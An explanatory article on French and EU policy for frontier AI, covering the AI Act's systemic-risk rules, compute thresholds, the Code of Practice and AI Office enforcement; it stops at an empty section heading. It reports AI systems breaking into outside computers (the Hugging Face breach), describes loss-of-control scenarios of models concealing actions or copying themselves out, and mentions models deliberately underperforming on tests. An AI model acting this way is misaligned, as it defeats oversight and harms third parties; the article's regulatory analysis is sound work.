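# Long-term policy proposals on artificial intelligence in France and the European Union

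## Who can regulate advanced AI in France and the EU, and for what risks

Long-term policy on artificial intelligence (AI) deals with systems more capable than those in everyday use, and with harm that could affect a whole society. In France and the European Union, it consists of one large law already in force, the EU's AI Act of 2024, a few new public bodies, and many proposals not yet adopted. Some proposals would forbid certain capabilities, require tests before release or slow development down. Others would spend public money on European models, or make developers pay for the damage their models cause. Some backers think the main danger is that Europe will fall behind in AI, while others think it is that the technology is moving faster than anyone can make it safe. Most of the rules they ask for would have to come from the EU, because the AI Act has taken a good deal of power over AI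 away from national parliaments.

### The models and the risks

The AI Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained core, and a system, which is the product a company builds around it, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The provider is the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market, for payment or free of charge.

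"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI available at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year can be well behind it the next. It is not a legal term. The closest term in the AI Act is "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act treats the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of such capabilities.

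Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to these high-impact capabilities. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. This definition is broad, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples that include both easier development of chemical or biological weapons and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale".

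Catastrophic risk has a much higher threshold than systemic risk. It involves mass death, lasting damage to a whole society, or irreversible harm. Suppose thousands of employers sort applications with products built on one model, and the model marks women down. That is a systemic risk, because the model's wide use turns one flaw into discrimination across a continent. It is not a catastrophic one, because people can find the flaw, correct it and compensate those who lost out. A model that could guide a small group through making a contagious pathogen poses both risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only general-purpose models, so it would exclude a specialised protein-design program, even though such a program might help cause the same epidemic. Much of the argument in later cases is about the difference between systemic and catastrophic risk. Fines and damages after the event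 can deal with a biased hiring tool, but people who worry about catastrophes want tests and limits before a company releases a model, or even before it trains one.

When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. Apart from threats to fundamental rights, there are four, and each would come about in its own way:

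- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: a model gives people without expert training the knowledge and step-by-step troubleshooting that making or spreading such a weapon used to require.
- Cyber offence: attackers use a model to find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, and so disable hospitals, banks or power grids.
- Loss of control: an AI system works towards something its developers did not intend, and conceals its actions or copies itself elsewhere, until people can no longer correct it or shut it down.
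- Harmful manipulation: a model deceives or pressures very large numbers of people, with messages fitted to each of them, and so sways an election or leads them to act against their own interests.

By late 2026 the best AI systems not only answered questions but also worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of November 2026 by the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, described AI as "increasingly capable, operationally autonomous, and pervasive" and argued that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. Proposals about loss of control, or about AI that transforms the economy, once were about a future decades away. Policymakers now discuss them for the next few years, partly because early forms of the relevant abilities have appeared and partly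 because laws take time. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, and at that pace a law proposed in 2027 would appear in 2030.

### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the 27 governments sit, then amend the proposal, and it becomes law only if both approve the same text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and negotiators reached an informal deal in December 2023. The Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May, and it was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The institutions can go faster. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act and postponed some of its rules, took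 less than eight months from the Commission's proposal to the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July.

To pass laws of this kind, the Council needs the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. France has about 15% of that population. To block a law, it needs at least three other governments to join it, and together they must represent more than 35% of the population.

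EU laws come in two main forms, regulations and directives. The Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court and a legal adviser to the state, explains the difference in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026). A regulation is binding in every part and applies directly in every member state. A directive obliges each state to reach a result but leaves it the choice of form and means, so the national parliament has to write it into national law, a step known as transposition. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that a regulation also binds private companies without any national law, and that people can rely on it in ordinary courts. The AI Act is a regulation and applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, so a company in California has the same duties as one in Paris.

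Besides these laws there are non-binding texts, and proposals often take this form because it is quicker. A communication sets out what the Commission thinks or plans to do. It does not bind companies, so a "red line" announced in one would forbid nothing until a law took it up. Guidelines explain how the Commission reads a law. A cautious company follows them, but the EU's Court of Justice may read the law differently. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists five sets of guidelines on the AI Act between February 2025 and July 2026, one of them still a draft. A code of practice is also voluntary, but a provider can sign the Code of Practice of July 2025 and follow it to show that it complies with the Act. A provider that refuses has the same legal duties and has to prove compliance some other way.

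### What France can still decide

The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the single market. The preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explains that some member states had begun to explore their own rules, and that 27 different regimes would have split the market. The preamble's first paragraph therefore bars member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. The Conseil d'Etat calls this exhaustive harmonisation.

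*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Act's main effect is probably to displace national power over AI. The Act covers almost all AI systems but places substantive duties on only a fraction of them. The EU requires little of the rest, and member states may not add stricter requirements. The article does not object to harmonisation as such, but it suggests that a French politician who promises "a law on AI" has less room to legislate than voters may suppose.

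France still has some room to act on its own, most of all in national security. Article 2 of the AI Act, set out in full in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched and exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or security purposes. France can also fund research, computing centres and public bodies such as INESIA, its institute for evaluating AI, within the EU's limits on state aid. It writes EU directives into French law, including those on product liability and cybersecurity. It also votes in the Council, and its parliament can press the government beforehand through non-binding resolutions, as in the Sénat's *Proposition de résolution européenne* (2026) on the AI Omnibus.

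France must also name and staff the authorities that police most AI systems (the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself). If a state does this badly, the law has no force on its territory. Only three of the 27 member states had designated both required authorities by early 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). In August 2026, the Commission was still reminding governments that enforcement depends on designating them.

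Courts and rules of evidence are also a national matter, as a recent French copyright bill shows. In December 2025 a group of senators proposed that judges should presume an AI provider had used a protected work whenever some indication made this plausible, unless the provider proved otherwise. The Conseil d'Etat found that France could pass such a law. The bill changed how an author proves a claim, but not the definition of an infringement or the EU's rules on AI. The Senate adopted it, and the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) records that it reached the lower house on 9 April. The International Publishers Association's *French publishers call for government support* reports that 110 amendments were then filed, most of them by President Macron's coalition, and that the bill's supporters saw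 this as obstruction. The same reasoning could apply to people injured by an AI system, who also have difficulty proving what happened inside a company's model.

Italy has taken the broader approach of passing a general AI law. After its government notified the European Commission of the draft, the Commission issued a detailed opinion on 5 November 2024 that, according to Hogan Lovells, stressed the need for alignment with the AI Act. The law entered into force in October 2025, and according to Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law*, one of its articles rules out any obligation beyond those in EU law. The law still names the national authorities, makes harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by one to five years in prison, reserves judicial decisions for human judges and authorises up to €1 billion of investment.

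### Could France require a licence for frontier models?

EU law would very probably not allow France to require that a national authority test and license a frontier model before anyone may offer it in the country. The AI Act already sets out what providers of these models must do before and after they sell them, and an additional national permit would be a restriction on marketing.

The ban on national restrictions appears in the preamble and mentions AI systems, not models. A defender of the law could point to both facts, but they offer only a weak defence. Preamble paragraphs are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, as the guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. And since users only encounter a model inside some system, banning an unlicensed model also bans every product built with it.

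The treaty allows exceptions to harmonised rules, but they would be hard to apply here. Under Article 114, as reproduced by the German workplace-safety commission KAN, a state may introduce stricter rules after harmonisation only on the basis of new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and only for a problem specific to that state. An engineered pandemic would not be specific to France. States may keep older rules on broader grounds, such as public security, but France had no licensing law to keep. The EU's e-Commerce Directive, published on EUR-Lex, is a further obstacle because it forbids states to require prior authorisation specifically for online services, which probably include a model that customers use over the internet.

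National security gives France a better argument. The government might say that access to a model that could help someone build a weapon is a security matter and therefore outside the Act. But the Court of Justice has not allowed states to succeed merely by invoking national security, and Verfassungsblog describes the many conditions it has set. The Act also still applies to systems that serve both civilian and security purposes, as every commercial chatbot does. An emergency order against one model, supported by evidence of a particular threat, would seem to have a fair chance in court, while a permanent licence requirement for all frontier models would not.

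The law is less clear on whether France could require a licence to train a model, as opposed to a licence to sell one. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so France arguably remains free to regulate these activities. But the preamble lists "development" among the things that states may not restrict. It also says the exemption is meant to protect research, which does not suggest an intention to leave room for national rules. Even if the courts accepted a training licence, it would apply only to training in France. It would burden Mistral, the leading French developer, but not the American and Chinese companies that train most frontier models.

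The French state has more freedom as a user of AI than as a regulator. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that EU law does not apply when a public authority decides not to deploy an AI system, or decides to assess its effects on fundamental rights more thoroughly than the AI Act requires. Ministries and hospitals could therefore refuse models that had not passed a French assessment, which would give some providers a real incentive to pass one. But a licence that bound OpenAI, Google and Mistral alike would require an amendment to the Act. Only the Commission can propose one, and France would then have to find a majority for it in the Council and the Parliament.

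## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act lets companies release frontier models in the EU without a licence, a requirement that France could not impose on its own. Articles 51 to 56 require companies to notify the European Commission of such a model, assess and reduce its risks themselves, and report serious incidents. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, the duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them, including with fines, from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

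### Which models the rules cover

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also manage that risk. The amount of computation used to train a model is the starting point for deciding whether it is general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk.

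The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written prompt into images or video. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step by a computer. An earlier draft of the guidelines put the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary. The threshold is a rule of thumb. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the example of a model that passes it but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A smaller model can count if it handles a wide range of tasks.

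The AI Act itself sets the compute threshold for systemic risk. *Article 51*, as published on the European Commission's website, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

A common approximation shows what this means in practice:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Calculating how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3.6 times the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion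 parameters on the same data takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The smaller model would cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared the two methods. If a company trained the 400-billion-parameter model on 16,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP after 18 days and last about 65 days in total.

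A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies will usually know early, because they settle the model's size and reserve the chips well before training starts. Erben and colleagues proposed that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run, and asked for more clarity on how certain a company has to be that it will cross the threshold.

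### Arguing out of the category, and being put into it

The provider may argue with its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider. If it refuses, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider cannot delay them by making a weak case.

This argument becomes available to more providers each year, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones and these keep improving. A company that trained the 400-billion-parameter model in late 2026 could reasonably say that 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP no longer puts a model among the most advanced. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, suggests a second possible defence. It points out that the Act defines systemic risk separately from the classification rules,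 and argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and pose a risk of the kind the definition describes. On that reading, a provider should win if it can show that either is missing.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools, according to a set of questions and answers from the Commission. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

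### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many firms take an existing model and train it further. Under the guidelines, a firm that does this becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. For the model above, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so hardly any customer would reach it. A firm that does has basic duties only for its modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the firm takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The one-third rule applies only to these downstream firms. When the original developer keeps training its model, Orrick explains, the result is a later stage of the same model.

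The rule spares thousands of small companies a great deal of paperwork, but the compute used for a modification is a poor indicator of its effects. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so whoever does it does not become a provider under the rule.

### The four duties and the Code that explains them

Article 55 gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties:

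- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how many days count as "undue delay". The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lets providers rely on a code of practice for this until the EU has a formal technical standard.

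The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, which took nine months, according to a statement by the chairs that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The European Commission (2025) reported in a consultation paper that more than 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others contributed. The third draft appeared in March 2025, and the final text followed on 10 July, somewhat later than the Commission had planned. Two short chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, covers only models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

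### What signatories promise

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has ten commitments. Under Commitment 1, the provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will judge and control risk across all its models. It must have the framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The provider gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.

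For each model, the provider then identifies the systemic risks (Commitment 2). Every signatory must examine four: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for others, and the Code suggests many, including discrimination, damage to mental health and concentration of power. The provider has some discretion over these other risks and might decide, for instance, that its model's bias in hiring is not a systemic risk. It cannot reach that conclusion about biological weapons without the full analysis.

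That analysis (Commitment 3) combines tests of the model with research on how harm might occur, to estimate how likely and severe it would be. Several requirements guard against tests that make a model look safer than it is. Testers must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must allow for the possibility that the model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, 20 working days is suitable for most evaluations.

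The provider compares the results with its own risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability (Commitment 4). For biological weapons, a provider might set one tier at the ability to explain published laboratory methods, and a higher one at the ability to help a novice work out why an experiment failed. At least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities. In its framework, the provider must state which safeguards each tier requires and when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The Code lets the provider choose the levels and sets no numerical limit on risk.

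If the risk is unacceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests, the provider promises not to develop the model further, use it internally or release it. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The safeguards may concern the model's behaviour (Commitment 5), such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests or giving vetted users access first. Others protect the model from theft (Commitment 6). At a minimum, the provider must be able to withstand an attack by a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also guard against insiders, which under the Code include AI models, since a model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

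Providers must give the AI Office a Model Report by the model's release date (Commitment 7). In it, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did, and describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. Providers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends a shorter one in the meantime, so the AI Office may receive the complete evidence after the model's release.

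Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. A provider that goes without outside evaluators must allow for the additional uncertainty. After release, the provider must also give independent researchers free access, and it may not normally hold back their findings for more than 30 working days.

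Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. The executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development, where the pressure to release is greatest. The wording left enough doubt that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal interpretation and a detailed checklist more than a year after the Code appeared. Under Commitment 10, the provider keeps records for at least ten years and, where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, publishes summaries of its framework and reports.

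### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Commitment 9 specifies in days what "without undue delay" means. The days are counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model contributed.

| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
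| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines seem to depend more on how fast the damage can spread than on how grave it is, which would explain why providers have more time to report a death than a data breach. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has published a template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. Providers don't have to report a near miss separately, but they may have to revise their Model Report because of it.

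Critics have found these rules both too loose and too demanding. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code requires risk tiers and indicators without explaining how companies should turn them into a working risk management system. The drafters left out such detail because methods of testing AI change so quickly that a detailed manual would soon be out of date, so the Code repeatedly calls for the "state of the art" instead. But a company that chooses its own tiers and judges whether it has met them can satisfy every commitment on paper, so much depends on whether the AI Office has the expertise to challenge the company's reasoning.

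### Who signed, and who refused

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and three French developers, Mistral AI, LINAGORA and Pleias. Many of the others are small, and the safety chapter probably does not apply to them. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently.

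Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far. It has to prove by other means that it meets the duties on copyright and transparency.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does add detail, since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, forecasts of future capabilities or the separation of risk management from product development. But Meta can still meet the four duties in another way. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list of signatories either.

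The European Commission promises companies that sign the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Even so, the Commission said before enforcement began that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were applying it.

### Is training compute a good test?

*Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that training compute correlates with a model's capability and risk, can be measured early and can be checked by outsiders. Regulators can know how much compute a model will use before training begins, but they can test its abilities only once it exists and count its users only after release. The paper accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and defends it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

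The compute threshold becomes a worse filter as methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better techniques cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year. If a model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, an equally dangerous one would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP two years later, which is below the threshold.

The threshold also covers models that are far from the frontier. As chips become cheaper, more companies train such models above 10^25 FLOP, and each must either accept the full duties or argue for an exemption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. This would relieve the developers of ordinary models, including the 400-billion-parameter one, but it would also exclude more models that are small, efficient and capable. Lowering the threshold would include more of those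 capable models but also more ordinary ones, so no single number can correct both errors.

Another difficulty, noted in *Beyond Training* (2026), is that the Act's threshold ignores compute used after training. Many models give better answers if they can reason for longer, which uses more compute for each answer. The paper lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier capabilities while staying under the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute on each answer.

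The Act partly covers the first three. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total includes compute used to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The general-purpose rules also apply to a smaller version derived from a large model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The classification does not count compute spent on answers. This gap is smaller once a model has been classified, because the Code requires testers to adjust the amount of reasoning time and treats a large increase in it as a reason to update the Model Report.

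Specialised models are a harder case. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, because the Act lets it consider more than compute. The argument shows how much unused power the Commission has, but it is weak on whether ESM3 counts as general-purpose, as the Act requires. The guidelines use the ability to produce language, images or video as a criterion, and a model that does one kind of scientific work, however dangerous, does not easily fit that description.

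CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by a think tank on regulation, objects more broadly that thresholds based on compute alone depart from the Act's original principle, which was to regulate AI systems according to their use, whatever the technology behind them. Lawmakers added a separate regime for large models while the law was already under negotiation. CERRE's account of what happened is fair, but it is less clear what would replace compute before a model exists, when nobody can test it or count its users. The compute figures also come from the companies themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, so the regulator needs some way to check them.

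Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technological developments make this necessary. It would do so through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This is much quicker than passing a new law. The Act sets no formula or timetable for these amendments, so Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews with the help of expert groups. The AI Omnibus did not change Article 51, and the threshold in the version in force on 27 July 2026 is still 10^25 FLOP. The article also allows the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. This power looks more useful than changing the threshold, since a test of what a model can do would cover efficient models and exclude outdated ones.

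### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report found that a research model used only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role" in the breach. Most of the Act's duties depend on a model being placed on the market, which raises the question of whether the Act applied to a model that OpenAI had never sold.

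If a model reaches customers later, the Commission considers that its life begins with the large pre-training run and that the duties apply from then on, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains. The Commission also considers a model to be placed on the market if a company uses it only internally, in processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. For example, a bank that built its own model to decide on loans could not avoid the rules by keeping it in-house.

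It is difficult to argue that the Act covers a model that only does AI research, because its developer could rely on two exemptions. One is for work done before a model goes on the market, and the other is for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use and treats the research exemption as a particularly complex objection. One reply is that research must be the model's sole purpose, so the exemption does not apply if the same model also writes code for a commercial chatbot. The argument for coverage is weakest for a laboratory in California whose research model serves no European customers, because the model has hardly any link to the EU market.

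The gap matters most for the risk of losing control of AI. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential ways a developer can use an unreleased model. Such a model has privileged access to the company's computers and could help build its successor before any outsider has tested it.

The Code partly closes the gap for companies that have signed it. They promise to test models at chosen points during development, to guard against a model copying itself to outside systems, and to describe in the Model Report how they have used the model to develop others. If the Act covers the research model in the Hugging Face case, the company has to report a serious breach of this kind within five days. But the full risk assessment is due only before release, so a company may use a model internally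 for months before completing one. Amending the Act so that extensive internal use alone triggers its obligations would remove the doubt about whether it covers such models. The EU would also have to say when its law applies to research done entirely abroad, and the US government would probably object.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. The Act does not require providers of free and open-source models to prepare documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, or to appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify for these exemptions, the developer must not make money from access to the model. A licence that is free for researchers but requires companies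 to pay does not qualify, according to PPC Land.

These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. A provider that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties as one that keeps them secret, but some of those duties are much harder for it to perform. If OpenAI discovers that criminals are misusing ChatGPT, it can block their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this to copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. The Code therefore calls for safeguards that suit the way a company releases its model and can withstand attempts to remove them by further training. It also suggests that a provider could begin with limited access and publish the weights later.

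Supporters of open models can object that no known safeguard reliably survives such tampering, and that a strict reading of the rule would prevent anyone from publishing the most capable models. That would hurt European companies and universities that need open models to avoid relying on a few American firms. The reply is that the rule applies the same standard to everyone. A provider may publish a model if the risk is acceptable even without safeguards, but if the risk is acceptable only because of safeguards that any user can remove, the provider ought to say so in its assessment.

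The Code is more lenient about security. It does not require protection against theft for a model that is less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little. This makes sense for each model separately, but it means that every stronger open-weight release lowers the protection required of other developers, even if the company releasing it never signed the Code.

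## How the rules are enforced and how enforcement could be strengthened

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were binding for a year before anyone could punish a company for ignoring them. The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. In the weeks before, AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers, so the Commission faced its first serious case before it had finished hiring people to handle it. Only the Commission's AI Office can enforce these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so no French authority can use them to open its own case against OpenAI or Mistral.

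### From a question to a ban

The AI Office usually starts supervision without using its formal powers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office says its preferred first tool is "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials ask a company how it meets its duties. The company has good reason to answer, since the alternative is an investigation.

If talks do not settle the matter, the mildest formal step is a request for information under Article 91. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office can demand technical documentation, training data summaries, Model Reports and other evidence from any provider of a general-purpose model. A company that does not reply gets a second request and risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.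 Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine, so the Commission can penalise a provider without proving that its model is dangerous.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when documents are not enough, or after the Act's scientific panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. The Office may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

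Under Article 93, the Office can then require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal would be drastic, because every European company with a product built on the model would lose access to the model. It would also have no effect on a model that a company uses only internally and has never sold.

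A provider can settle before that point by offering commitments. The Commission can make these legally binding and then close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. For example, if a model escaped from a test, the company might promise to run similar tests only on computers with no physical connection to the internet.

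The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101, up to a ceiling that depends on its size:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is 3% of turnover, or €600 million, because that is more than €15 million. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A young company with sales of €50 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access, but Article 101 lists both refusals among the offences that carry fines of up to 3%.

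The ceiling on fines, 3% of annual sales, is lower than under the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms (6%) or its data protection law (4%). For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be €600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. If keeping a release date is worth more than that to the company, the threat of losing the European market probably matters more than the fine.

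### Who does the work

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had given the European Parliament a slightly higher figure. She said that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members*).

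The Office has grown quickly. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, some 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* by Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament who wanted more than 200. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission announced another 38 on 31 July 2026. The news site Forkast puts the new total at about 165 and lists lawyers, paralegals and operations staff among the recruits, so only some of them will test models. The Office also needs staff for other work. In late 2025 it planned to hire 53 people to take on centralised enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

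Money is part of the AI Office's difficulty in hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with. The British government also exempted its institute from much of the usual civil service procedure, and at least two people left the AI Office to join it in 2025.

Outside experts make up for some of this. The Scientific Panel's 60 independent members advise the AI Office and the national authorities. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser and helps with testing and evaluation.

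The Office also depends on people who come forward. The European Commission has opened three confidential channels: one for complaints about AI systems the Office supervises, one for whistleblowers who work with providers, and one for companies that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower channel may be the most valuable. Customers can notice that a chatbot misbehaves, but only an insider is likely to know that a company skipped a test before release or played down an incident in its laboratory.

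### The first test: OpenAI and Anthropic

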